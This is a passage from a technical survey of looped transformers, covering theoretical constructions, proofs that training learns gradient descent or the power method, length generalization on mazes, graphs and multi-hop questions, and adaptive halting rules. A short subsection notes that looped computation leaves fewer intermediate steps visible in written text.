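A model can also mix the two methods. Zhou and Lu's Turing machine simulation runs L loops for each written token, so it writes fewer tokens, but the total number of loops stays about the same.

Their worked example uses a queue of seven symbols and three loops per token. At each step, the machine removes one symbol from the front of the queue and adds one at the back. On one pass, the model carries out steps 6, 7 and 8 in its three loops, then writes the resulting state 9. The next pass covers steps 9, 10 and 11 and writes state 12, so states 7, 8, 10 and 11 never appear in the text.

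Each loop can read only what the same loop stored at earlier positions, so the second loop can't read what the first loop stored. Zhou and Lu therefore make each queue one symbol longer than a multiple of L, such as 7 when L = 3, so that each symbol is in the right store when the machine needs it. The first six symbols must already be in their stores at the start, but Zhou and Lu don't prove that reading an ordinary prompt would put them there.

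The precision stays constant because rounding makes attention's selections exact. Zhou and Lu use 32-bit arithmetic and give the correct position a score 256 higher than every other. The method fails if the software caps the scores or adds a small constant to softmax's denominator.

For a tape with a million cells, one setting of the construction replaces roughly 1,000 tokens per machine step with one token and 1,000 loops, ignoring constant factors. Zhou and Lu chose the weights by hand and do not claim that training would produce them. They suspect learning them could be difficult, because next-token prediction gives no direct feedback on the steps between tokens.

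### What an observer can read

The same serial computation can therefore leave a readable record or none. A reader of the written evaluation of the formula sees 1,023 bits and can check each one against the two values it came from, while a reader of the looped evaluation sees only the answer. In Zhou and Lu's simulation, the reader sees every L-th state and would have to rerun the machine to recover the states in between.

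With an ordinary transformer, any serial computation longer than its stack of layers has to pass through the text it writes, although people may not be able to understand that text. If a looped model can run more loops on larger problems, the length of its text no longer limits how much serial reasoning it can do. Zhou and Lu conjecture something similar about practical reasoning models.

The hidden steps still exist in the model's activations, where researchers can look for them. This would be easy in Saunshi and colleagues' construction, because each blank ends up holding the embedding of the token that the original model would have written. There is no particular reason to expect a trained model to store its steps this way.

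Some researchers now train models to reason in loops instead of in text. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a model that refines a fixed set of hidden vectors over several loops, with training targets that come from compressed written reasoning. Other models combine the two methods. *LoopCoder-v2* reports that one extra loop and written reasoning together improved a coding model's results by more than the sum of their separate gains. It attributes this to the text dividing the problem into steps while the loop improves the representation behind each step. If so, someone reading such a model's text would see the main steps but not the additional work within them.

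## Can training find looped algorithms?

Training can find some simple looped algorithms, and for a few tasks researchers have proved that it does. The algorithms in these proofs repeat one matrix operation, and the architecture and starting weights fix much of the procedure in advance. None of the proofs covers a general-purpose machine such as the SUBLEQ transformer.

### What an existence proof leaves open

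Training changes a model's weights step by step to lower a *loss*, a measure of error on the training examples. Whether training reaches weights that run an algorithm depends on the starting weights, the examples and the loss. The constructions in earlier sections don't specify any of these.

The sharp attention that these constructions use for lookups is also hard to train. When softmax gives an address almost no weight, the gradient with respect to that address's score is almost zero too. So if attention has settled sharply on the wrong cell, there is almost no training signal toward the right one. Flat attention avoids this problem, but it returns an average of all cells, which is useless as a lookup.

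A loss computed only on final answers also rewards shortcuts, such as the one learned by the parity models that needed about 1.3 loops on average.

### Learning to fit a function from the prompt

Much of the research on this question uses *in-context regression*. Each prompt contains n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and a new input, the query, whose label the model must predict. In the simplest version, the labels follow a linear rule y = w·x, where w is a list of d numbers that changes with every prompt. The model can't store w in its weights, so it has to infer w from the examples. Least squares does this exactly but involves inverting a matrix. Gradient descent approaches the same answer by repeating a simple step, so it suits a looped model.

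In 2023, *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* compared a single looped layer of 0.79 million parameters with a 12-layer stack of 9.48 million, both with ordinary softmax attention. The tasks involved linear functions of 20 variables, sparse linear functions in which only three of the variables matter, decision trees of depth 4, and neural networks with 100 hidden units. The looped models were trained with 20 loops on both linear tasks, 70 on the decision trees and 12 on the neural networks. The training loss was the average error over the last 5 to 15 loops, which encouraged the model to reach a good answer and stay there.

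The looped layer matched the stack on three tasks and beat it on sparse linear functions, but it needed more computation to do so. On linear regression, 12 loops were not enough to match the 12-layer stack, and matching an eight-layer stack took roughly 20 loops.

The models were also far less precise than least squares, a textbook algorithm. With 40 examples of a sparse linear function, the looped model's error was 0.0006 and the stack's was 0.0017, while that of least squares was about 10⁻¹³. When the inputs were three times as large as in training, the looped model did worse than the stack. The paper concludes that its models imitate an algorithm on the training distribution and have not learned one that works for all inputs.

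### Proofs that training reaches gradient descent

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, study a simpler model in which they can follow training mathematically. It uses *linear attention*, which leaves out softmax and takes the match scores themselves as weights. Each loop carries out the update

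w(t+1) = w(t) + A × (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − w(t)·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where the sum runs over the n examples. The bracket is the part of label yᵢ that the current estimate w(t) doesn't explain. The sum points in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, and the matrix A, called a *preconditioner*, sets how far to move in each direction. The model never writes down w(t). It replaces each label with its unexplained part, and the query's position accumulates the prediction.

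Suppose x is a single number and the true rule is y = 4x. The prompt contains the examples (1, 4) and (0.5, 2), and the model has to predict the label of 2. Let A = 1. In the first loop, the update is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 2 = 2.5. In the second, it is (1.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.9375.

| Loops done | Implied w | Unexplained parts of the labels | Prediction for x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 and 2 | 0 |
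| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 and 0.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.4375 | 0.5625 and 0.28125 | 6.875 |

The correct prediction is 8, and each loop leaves 37.5% of the remaining error.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the best A is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. They also prove that training gets close to this A when the inputs vary equally in all directions. The loss is not convex, so in principle training could stall on a flat stretch. The proof rules this out by showing that, with L loops, the squared length of the gradient is at least

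(1/16) × loss^((2L−1)/L)

until the loss falls to a certain floor. While the loss is above the floor, there is always a slope to follow.

In this model, every choice of A gives some version of gradient descent, so the architecture supplies the procedure and training only finds good step sizes. Even so, the result proves that training can tune an optimizer inside a network's activations. The optimizer's objective is to fit the examples in the prompt.

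A model that had learned gradient descent with fixed step sizes would also fail the 2023 test with larger inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues guarantee good predictions on new data only if its covariance is less than twice the training covariance in every direction. Tripling the inputs multiplies the covariance by nine, so each loop would multiply the error by about 1 − 9 = −8, and the predictions would diverge. The 2023 models' failure therefore doesn't show that they had learned something other than gradient descent.

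### A guarantee no better than one step

The floor in this proof turned out to be very high. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, point out that the guaranteed loss is no better than what a model without loops gets from a single gradient step. Leaving out constant factors, the two are

d^(5/2) L 4^L / √n for L loops, and d² / n for one step.

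The guaranteed loss divided by the loss from one step is L 4^L √(dn), which is always greater than 1. With ten variables (d), 1,000 examples (n) and two loops (L), the guaranteed loss is 320, while one step gives 0.1 and a model that always outputs zero gives 10. The factor 4^L makes the guarantee worse as loops are added.

This weakness is in the proof, and the trained models did much better. In Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments with ten variables, more loops gave a lower loss, and one layer looped L times did about as well as L separate layers. With five variables, A came close to its predicted value even when the prompt had fewer examples than variables, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

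Huang and colleagues repair the guarantee with a tighter estimate of how much the covariance of one prompt's examples differs from the average. Large differences are exponentially rare, so they add little to the expected loss. If n is at least proportional to d L² log² d, a number of loops proportional to log d is enough to bring the trained model's loss below any chosen power of 1/d.

The logarithm appears because each loop shrinks the error by a constant factor. Suppose there are 1,024 variables, each adding 1 to the initial loss, and each loop halves the error in every direction. The loss is the squared error, so each loop cuts it to a quarter, and ten loops reduce it from 1,024 to about 0.001.

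The main theorem of Huang and colleagues shows that a one-layer model learns to write a sequence of improving estimates of w, each one gradient step after the last. Training gives this model the correct estimate at every step, whereas the looped model gets feedback only on its final prediction. In the proof, training can also change both of the one-layer model's weight matrices, while in the looped model it changes only A.

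The best shared weights can also differ from the textbook choice. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) solves the case of two loops and two variables exactly. The best matrix only stretches or shrinks the gradient along each axis when there are fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it when there are 15 or more.

### Normalization and the power method

Real transformers also use *layer normalization*, which rescales each position's vector to a standard length. Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026) include it in a looped model with linear attention in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*. The task is to find the leading principal component of a set of vectors of length 1, which is the direction in which the vectors together extend furthest. The input is a matrix X, whose columns are these vectors, and a random first guess a. The loss measures only how far the final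 output is from the leading principal component.

During training, each loop of the model performs the update

a := (a + ρ XXᵀa) / ‖a + ρ XXᵀa‖,

where ρ is the product of two learned numbers and the division gives the result length 1. As training continues, ρ grows in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. The term a then matters less and less, and the update approaches a := XXᵀa / ‖XXᵀa‖. This is the power method, which Giannou and colleagues had programmed into a looped transformer by hand.

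For example, take five vectors: three copies of (1, 0, 0), one of (0, 1, 0) and one of (0, 0, 1). Multiplying by XXᵀ triples the first coordinate and leaves the others unchanged. The leading direction is (1, 0, 0), and the first guess is (1, 2, 2) divided by 3.

| Loops done | With ρ = 1 | With very large ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) | (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |
| 1 | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | (0.73, 0.49, 0.49) |
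| 2 | (0.82, 0.41, 0.41) | (0.95, 0.21, 0.21) |

With ρ = 1, the first coordinate doubles relative to the others in each loop. With very large ρ, it triples.

Without normalization, a large ρ would also make the output vector very long. Wu and colleagues show that training then leads to a finite ρ, even if it trains each loop to match the correct result of one power step. The looped model still converges to the right direction, but more slowly than the power method.

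The paper calls its result an "algorithmic implicit bias" because gradient descent arrives at the power method although many other procedures could solve the task. This reading needs some qualification, because the starting weights already have the right structure and the data has the same distribution in every direction. Under these conditions, only two numbers change during training, and any positive ρ gives a version of the power method, so training again mainly determines the speed. The proof does show that the other entries of the weight matrices stay at zero although training is free to change them. In an experiment with a finite dataset, 16 dimensions and ten loops, they also stayed small.

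### When hard examples teach a shortcut

In these proofs, the architecture leaves little room for a wrong method. Graph connectivity does allow a wrong method, and trained models often learn it. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs with an 8% chance of an edge between each pair of nodes. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, or two separate groups of ten fully connected nodes, they almost never got every pair right. More layers and other training settings didn't help.

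To explain this, Ye and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer without softmax. It is not looped, because its layers have separate weights, but each layer can perform the same operation. A layer multiplies three copies of its state, which joins three known paths end to end. The model can therefore find paths of up to three edges after one layer, nine after two and 27 after three. A graph's *diameter* is the number of edges on the shortest path between its two most distant connected nodes. With L layers, the model can solve every graph with a diameter of at most 3^L. If its weights are non-negative, it must fail on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1.

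Trained models reached the same limit. A two-layer model was at least 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to nine edges apart but unreliable beyond that. A three-layer model's limit was 27 edges. A chain of ten nodes has a diameter of nine and a fully connected group has a diameter of one, so two layers are enough for both kinds of graph on which the ordinary transformers failed.

The failures come from a shortcut. Ye and colleagues prove that if relabelling the nodes doesn't change how a layer works, the layer's weights split into two parts. One part composes paths, and the other is the shortcut, which uses only node *degrees* (the number of edges at each node) to predict that two nodes with many edges are connected. The shortcut often works on random graphs, where well-connected nodes tend to belong to the same large cluster. It fails on two separate fully connected groups, where every node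 has nine neighbours but no path links the groups.

The training data determines whether the model relies mainly on the path-composing part or the degree rule. Early in training, both grow, because both help with easy pairs. Disconnected graphs then weaken the degree rule, because it predicts connections that don't exist. Connected nodes more than 3^L edges apart strengthen it. The path-composing part can't connect them, so the model can reduce its loss on these pairs only by relying more on degrees. With enough such pairs, the model learns the degree rule, and its answers get worse even on graphs it could have solved.

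Ye and colleagues therefore removed all graphs with a diameter above nine from the training data of the ordinary two-layer transformer. The model then generalized to the two chains and the two fully connected groups. A small share of harder graphs did not hurt one-layer models, whose limit is a diameter of three, but those trained only on diameters of up to two failed to generalize to longer paths. Training worked best when the data included graphs up to the model's limit.

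For a looped model, the number of training loops should set this limit. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* that a looped attention block can also reach 3^L edges after L loops. Training reduces the block's behaviour to one number, which would be 1 for the ideal rule. This number usually ends somewhat below 1 because the model compensates for connections that its training loops leave unfinished. The bias can create false connections if the block later runs for many more loops.

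### Learning to simulate a Turing machine

The closest learning result for general computation is about transformers that write a chain of thought. These transformers can simulate any Turing machine, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows that training may not find a simulation that extends to longer inputs.

Kraus and colleagues use C-RASP, a small programming language whose main operation is to count the earlier positions that meet some condition. Earlier work proved that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP can express. This learner is given every correct example up to some length and chooses the simplest transformer that fits them all. Kraus and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP program with a finite alphabet produces every step of a chain of thought, the whole chain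 can solve only problems in TC⁰, the same limit that applies without written steps. Writing steps therefore makes it possible to solve problems outside this class, but doesn't make the solutions learnable in a form that works at all lengths.

Parity is inside TC⁰, and C-RASP has a simple chain of thought for it. The model alternates between writing "even" and "odd", comparing only two counts at each step, until it has written one more label than there are ones in the input. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last label is the answer.

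Simulating a Turing machine requires two operations that counting can't provide in general: copying arbitrary strings and finding the most recent symbol written to a tape cell. Pérez and colleagues built the second operation into their third decoder layer using exact fractions. This construction gives no reason to expect that training would find the operation.

Kraus and colleagues remove both obstacles by changing what the model writes. Each tape cell gets its own token, called a *signpost*, and the text records changes of value instead of values. If a cell's record contains "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1", it has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it now holds 1. The model can find this by counting, without knowing which change came last. With this format, the idealized learner finds a simulation of any Turing machine, and the simulation extends to longer inputs. The text is only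 a constant factor longer than the machine's running time, but the vocabulary grows with the problem. In experiments on parity, Boolean formulas and permutations, transformers trained from scratch failed on longer chains of thought, and signposts and records of changes improved their results.

The theorem doesn't apply to loops in depth, where one of the obstacles may be smaller. A looped model can overwrite a memory cell, so it doesn't have to search through old values for the latest one. But it still needs a distinct address for every cell.

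### What the positive proofs assume

The proofs about gradient descent, the power method and connectivity all simplify training in similar ways.

| Proof | Model | What training can change | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatmiry and colleagues | linear attention, looped | one matrix, A | the rest fixed in the right form |
| Huang and colleagues, looped version | linear attention, looped | one matrix, A | the rest fixed in the right form |
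| Wu and colleagues | linear attention with normalization, looped | two full matrices | zeros and one identity block |
| Ye and colleagues | attention without softmax, separate layers | a path part and a degree part in each layer | non-negative, the same for all nodes |
| Yang and colleagues | linear attention with normalized rows, looped | two full matrices | positive, the same for all nodes |

- **Linear attention.** Without softmax, the models have no sharp lookup to learn, so the proofs avoid the flat slopes that make addressing difficult.
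- **Population loss.** Each proof uses the exact average loss over all possible inputs. Real training estimates it from a limited sample, which adds noise and lets a model memorize examples.
- **Symmetry.** The data has no preferred direction or node, or the weights start without one. This reduces large matrices to a few numbers that the researchers can follow. Ordinary training starts from random weights.
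- **One task.** Every example calls for the same procedure, so the model never has to work out which algorithm to run.

Also, none of these tasks needs a conditional jump. Each loop applies the same matrix operation whatever the result of the previous one. A program for the SUBLEQ transformer, or a search that backtracks after a dead end, has to test an intermediate result to choose its next step, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found such tests hard to train.

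## Does a trained loop solve harder problems when run for longer?

On several tasks, trained loops solve harder problems when they run for longer, but usually only within a limited range of loop counts. Too few loops leave the answer unfinished, and running past the range can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The width of this range depends largely on how the model was trained.

The first length tests on a looped transformer were discouraging. After training on 40-symbol sequences, the universal transformer of Dehghani and colleagues copied 35% of 400-symbol sequences without a mistake and reversed 46%. It failed on almost all additions. An ordinary transformer copied 3% and reversed 6%. When copying, the universal transformer got 91% of individual symbols right. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it would almost never copy all 400 symbols correctly, so they must have been concentrated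 in some of the sequences.

### Mazes and overthinking

Clearer evidence that extra loops help came from convolutional networks. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks that repeatedly apply one four-layer block. The networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 iterations and were tested on 13 × 13 mazes, where a maze counted as solved only if the network marked the exact path. They solved about half of the larger mazes with 20 iterations and over 70% with 25.

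Another task was prefix sums, in which the network outputs the parity of all the bits up to each position in a string. Looped networks trained on 32-bit strings got 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings right with the number of iterations used in training (9 to 11), and extra iterations raised their accuracy on longer strings above 90%. Ordinary networks with up to 528 separate layers never got more than 53% of the 40-bit strings right. In an example that Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted, the looped network settled the early bits of the answer first and the last bits in its final iteration, much like a program working through the string in order.

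In one of their maze examples, the output was correct after seven iterations, but a few pixels had changed by the ninth. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that such networks can fail completely when they run much longer than in training. They called this *overthinking*, a term Kaya, Hong and Dumitras had already used in the title of a 2019 paper.

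Bansal and colleagues prevented it with two changes. One, which they call recall, gives the block the original problem again at every iteration, as input injection does in a looped transformer. The other is a training method that runs the block for a random number of iterations, takes the resulting state as a new starting point, and trains the network to reach the solution within a random number of further iterations. The network therefore can't rely on the iteration number, and it learns to improve states that are partly wrong.

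Networks trained on 32-bit strings with both changes solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations, while networks with neither change solved none. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with both changes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. Those with recall alone solved 83%, and all networks without recall failed. The networks with both changes also solved 74 out of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, and got only one pixel wrong on another 20. Bansal and colleagues ran them for 2,000 iterations on these mazes, although training never used more than 30.

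These networks avoid overthinking because they settle at a *fixed point*, a state that the block leaves unchanged. Bansal and colleagues tested this by setting a network's whole state to zero after it had solved a maze, and the network solved the maze again. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network again solved the maze in its input. Such a network needs no precise stopping rule, because extra iterations do no harm.

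High accuracy on the mazes doesn't show whether a network uses a simple local rule or something closer to search. Schwarzschild and colleagues generated the mazes with a method that leaves exactly one route between any two squares. A local rule can therefore solve a maze by filling in dead ends until only the route remains, without ever comparing two routes.

On chess puzzles, where no such simple rule exists, the gains were much smaller. Recall and the new training together improved accuracy on harder puzzles by 4%. They also kept accuracy stable, while that of the other looped networks fell sharply after about 70 iterations. *DART* (2026) argues that a major difficulty in moving from easy to hard problems is that invalid solutions vastly outnumber valid ones. Its method changes the training but not the recurrent architecture.

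### Training with the correct number of loops

Fan and colleagues ran this kind of test on looped transformers, using tasks that can be solved by repeating one simple program. They write the program in RASP-L, a small language for operations that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform. A RASP-L program can combine sequences symbol by symbol and move information between positions, but it has no loops or branches and can do very little arithmetic on positions. Earlier work had found that transformers generalize well to longer inputs on tasks that have a RASP-L program, but poorly on parity, addition and copying with repeated symbols, for which nobody knows such a program.

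Fan and colleagues call a task *n-RASP-L* if a RASP-L program can solve it when allowed to repeat. The procedure prepares the input, applies one program P′ exactly T(n) times, and then tidies up the output. T(n) depends only on the length n, and equals n for both copying and parity.

For parity, the input is a string such as 1101, followed by an end marker and blanks. The preparation step replaces the marker and blanks with zeros and creates a second row of zeros for running answers. P′ then performs the shift and XOR from the first section on whole rows at once and fills the empty first position with a zero. The result appears at the fifth position, where the end marker was.

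| Loop | First five places of the input row | Bit at the fifth position | Running answer there |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 1 0 1 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 |

The final 1 is correct because the string has three ones. The last step fills the positions after the answer with blanks.

The looped transformers don't receive this program. For each training example, the model runs for T(n) loops, and the loss measures only the output after the last loop. The model can still learn useful intermediate steps because examples differ in length. The same weights have to produce the right answer for a seven-bit string after seven loops and for an eight-bit string after eight. Handling one more bit in each loop is a simple way to do well on both.

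The parity models used a block with only one layer and stayed nearly perfect at more than twice their training length. On addition and copying, the looped models were still almost perfect on inputs ten digits longer than any in training, while ordinary transformers that predict one token at a time failed at that length. Fan and colleagues also trained transformers that looped 20 times on every example. These did better than ordinary transformers on addition and copying but worse than models whose loop count varied with input length, so sharing weights explains only part of the success.

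Much of the help these models get comes from being given the correct loop count. It ties each loop to one bit and discourages shortcuts like the one in the parity models that needed only 1.3 loops on average. The main results also use the correct count at test time. For parity, the count follows from the length of the input, but the size of a maze's grid doesn't determine the length of the route, so a similar method for mazes would need to get the count from somewhere else.

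Even the successful models don't seem to follow the programs that Fan and colleagues wrote. In the written program for copying, an extra loop would shift the answer one place too far, but the trained copying models keep the right answer for some time after reaching it. The written program for parity would keep its answer during extra loops, because only zeros arrive after the last bit, but the trained parity models don't settle, so the exact stopping point matters.

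### A window of useful loop counts

Yang and colleagues train one attention block with K loops on graph connectivity, freeze its weights, and run it for more loops on harder graphs. They can calculate how many loops the block can run before additional ones may cause errors.

The state H is a table with one row and one column for each of the N nodes. It starts as a table P that describes one step of a random walk on the graph. In a graph made of paths, for instance, the walker moves to each neighbouring node with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays where it is. Each loop then performs the update

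H(t+1) = normalize(H(t) W H(t)ᵀ H(t) V),

where W and V are the learned weights and "normalize" rescales each row so that it adds up to one. With ideal weights, this multiplies three copies of H, so each loop triples the number of steps in the walk. After many steps, the walker is equally likely to be at any node it can reach and has no chance of being anywhere else. The model calls nodes i and j connected if the score

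H(i, j) / √(H(i, i) × H(j, j))

is above a threshold τ, which is 0.5 in all the experiments.

The trained block differs from the ideal one only in the single number described in the previous section, here called γ. After t loops its state is

H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E),

where every entry of E is 1/N, as if the walker could be anywhere in the whole graph. If γ = 1, E cancels out and only the walk remains. If γ is below 1, each loop moves the state closer to E. Training leads to

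γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1)).

Here κ is one less than the average number of separate components in the training graphs, and δ is the squared error that remains because the walk hasn't finished spreading after K loops. Moving towards E compensates for this error but weakens the useful part of the state, and later loops repeat the adjustment even though it is no longer needed.

The theorem guarantees correct answers for every pair of nodes if the number of test loops lies between

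log₃[ln(s(1 + τ)/(1 − τ)) / (−ln ρ)]

and

log₃[1 + (3^K − 1)/ln(1 + δ/κ) × ln(1 + τN/((1 − τ)s))].

In these formulas, s is the number of nodes in the largest component of the test graph. ρ is the largest eigenvalue of P below 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly a walk spreads through the graph. The lower limit is the time the walk needs to spread, so it depends only on the test graph and the threshold. The upper limit also depends on the training.

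Yang and colleagues' main example trains a block with three loops on graphs made of eight separate four-node paths, then tests it on two separate 16-node paths. Both graphs have 32 nodes. The training graphs have eight components, so κ = 7. After three loops the walk has taken 27 steps, which leaves δ ≈ 0.00155 and gives γ ≈ 0.999983. For the test graph, s = 16 and ρ ≈ 0.9904. The two limits are

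log₃(ln 48 / 0.00965) ≈ log₃ 401 ≈ 5.46

and

log₃(1 + 26/0.000221 × ln 3) ≈ log₃ 129,000 ≈ 10.71.

The theorem therefore guarantees success with 6 to 10 loops. Computing the scores directly from the formula for H(t) shows that 5 loops are also enough, so the theorem's conditions are slightly stricter than necessary.

| Loops | Power of γ in the state | Score for the two ends of one path | Score for nodes on different paths | Result |
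|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9998 | 0.00 | 0.00 | misses connections |
| 4 | 0.9993 | 0.09 | 0.00 | misses connections |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.68 | 0.00 | correct |
| 6 | 0.994 | 1.00 | 0.00 | correct |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.25 | correct |
| 11 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.64 | false connections |

The false connections come from E, which has a positive entry for every pair of nodes, including pairs with no path between them. The exponent of γ roughly triples with each loop, from 13 after three loops to 29,524 after ten and 88,573 after eleven, so a bias of 0.02% at the end of training grows until it dominates the state. With more loops, every score approaches 1 and the model classifies all pairs as connected. If the test graph has only one component, all pairs are connected, so there is no upper limit on the number of loops.

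The number of training loops strongly affects the window. If the block in this example trains with two loops instead of three, the upper limit drops to 4.5, and no loop count solves the test graph. With four, the upper limit rises to 27.3, but γ then differs from 1 by only about two ten-trillionths, far too little for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent. In a related experiment with 8,192 nodes, Yang and colleagues used 4,096-bit numbers to train on paths. After training on 13-node paths with three loops, the model solved paths of up to 18 nodes. Four training loops raised this to 56 nodes, five to 1,000, and six to at least 4,096, the longest they tried. They chose the best number of test loops after seeing the results.

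More training loops can also make learning harder. In one set of runs where γ started at about 0.96, models with up to four training loops converged, but those with six or eight barely improved. With eight loops, the part of the state that depends on the graph is initially multiplied by 0.96^3280, or about 10⁻⁵⁸, which leaves almost no gradient. Starting with γ close to 1 avoids this problem.

The theorem covers only connectivity and a simplified block, so other loops may fail for different reasons. Bansal and colleagues' training method works against such biases by starting from states the network has already produced.

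### Chaining facts without knowing the loop count

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested looped transformers that aren't given the correct number of loops. The models answer questions that chain several facts together. The test questions used made-up entities and relations, but a real-world example would be "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", which takes two steps, or *hops*, from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. The models learn the individual facts during training and must combine them without writing down the intermediate entities.

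Looping already helps with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. Kohli and colleagues showed the model some facts only on their own, never as part of a longer question. A four-layer block could combine these facts when it ran at least twice, but not when it ran once. A stack of eight separate layers could not combine them either. Kohli and colleagues explain that a stack may store a fact in its early layers, where it is no longer available for the second hop. A looped model reuses the same layers, so it can look up the fact at either hop.

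*DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that plain looping doesn't fully solve this kind of problem. After the first loop, the model's state often contains the intermediate answer, but in a form that differs from the embedding the next loop would normally read. *DiscoLoop* therefore passes a decoded token to the next loop along with the state. This improved results on two-hop questions, but the paper leaves open whether the method generalizes to more hops.

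For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities and ten relations. They trained the models first on single facts and two-hop questions, then added questions with one more hop each time accuracy reached 95%. During training, some models always ran the same number of loops, while another ran a random number between two and eight for each batch. The number of loops never depended on the number of hops in a question.

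When run for the same number of loops as in training, the models could answer questions only slightly longer than the longest they had learned. Extra loops let them answer longer ones, but only if they had trained with more than four loops.

| Loops in training | Longest questions in training | Longest questions solved with extra loops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |
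| 6 | 12 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops |
| random, 2 to 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops |

The last three rows compare models trained on the same questions, so the difference between 14 and 19 hops comes from the number of loops used in training, not harder examples. A model trained with random loop counts did better still when training continued for as long as it kept improving, because it had learned longer questions by then. It needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn questions of up to four hops, but at most about 8,000 for each additional hop, which suggests it had learned a reusable rule.

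These gains are much smaller than those on mazes, and overthinking limits them. In every model, the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor grew with more loops, peaked and then shrank. The peak was lower for questions with more hops, so those answers were the first to go wrong. The lead shrank more slowly in the model trained with random loop counts, but running that model for more than 15 loops didn't improve its results any further on questions longer than those in training. Giving the model the question again at every loop, which had worked well for mazes, didn't solve the problem.

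The outcome also depended on the starting weights. Kohli and colleagues normally set some weights to zero at first, so that each loop initially leaves the state unchanged. When they instead used standard random starting weights and trained the same five-loop model five times, the results varied. One model gained nothing from extra loops, and another solved harder questions and remained stable. The other three solved harder questions to varying degrees but got worse when looped too many times.

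Models in an earlier version of the experiment seemed far more successful because they could often guess the final entity from the last few relations in a question. Trained on up to 40 hops, they did well on questions with 80. To find out why, Kohli and colleagues took a 60-hop question and replaced parts of the model's internal state with the corresponding parts from a different question. Only replacing the parts for the last few relations had much effect on the answer. In that dataset, several entities could lead to the same one, so chains from different starting points tended to merge. Kohli and colleagues then redesigned the data so that no relation leads from two entities to the same one. Chains from different starting points can no longer merge, so the model has to use the whole question.

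## How does a looped model decide when to stop?

Most looped models that set their own loop count use a small learned unit that reads the state after each loop and outputs a probability of stopping. Researchers cap the number of loops, so this unit learns from a limited range of loop counts. Simpler rules stop the model when its answer looks certain or its state stops changing. These rules need no training of their own and have worked as well as the learned units in several tests.

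### Adaptive computation time

The universal transformer's halting rule comes from *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016). Graves let recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, update their state several times per item. Dehghani and colleagues applied this mechanism separately to each position in the universal transformer.

At each loop, a halting unit turns the position's vector into a number between 0 and 1. The model adds these numbers up, and the position halts when the running total reaches a threshold, which Graves set to 0.99. If the unit gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the total is 0.2 after one loop, 0.5 after two and 1.1 after three, so the position halts at loop 3.

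The output is an average of the states s₁, s₂ and s₃ after the three loops. Since 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 add up to more than 1, they can't all serve as weights. The method replaces the last one with the *remainder*, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives

0.2 s₁ + 0.3 s₂ + 0.5 s₃.

This average is useful only if a mixture of two states means something in between, and Graves assumes that it roughly does.

The code in Dehghani and colleagues' appendix mixes the states differently. Before adding a new state, it multiplies the old mixture by one minus the new state's weight, so the example becomes 0.07 s₁ + 0.15 s₂ + 0.5 s₃. The weights add up to only 0.72, and the last loop's state has more than two-thirds of that total. The code also freezes less than the paper's text suggests. When a position halts, its mixture stays fixed, but the code keeps updating the working state that other positions read. These updates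 continue until every position has halted or the model reaches its maximum number of loops.

### The price of a loop

With nothing to discourage extra loops, Graves expects a network to run for as long as it can. Training therefore adds a *ponder cost* to the loss,

τ × (N + R),

where N is the number of loops, R is the remainder and τ is a penalty that the researcher chooses. In the example, N + R is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. Gradient descent can't follow N, which changes in whole steps, so it treats N as constant and reduces R. If the first halting value rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the remainder falls to 0.3 and the sum to 3.3. If the second then rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the total reaches 1 after two loops. The position now halts one loop earlier, and the sum drops to 2.6.

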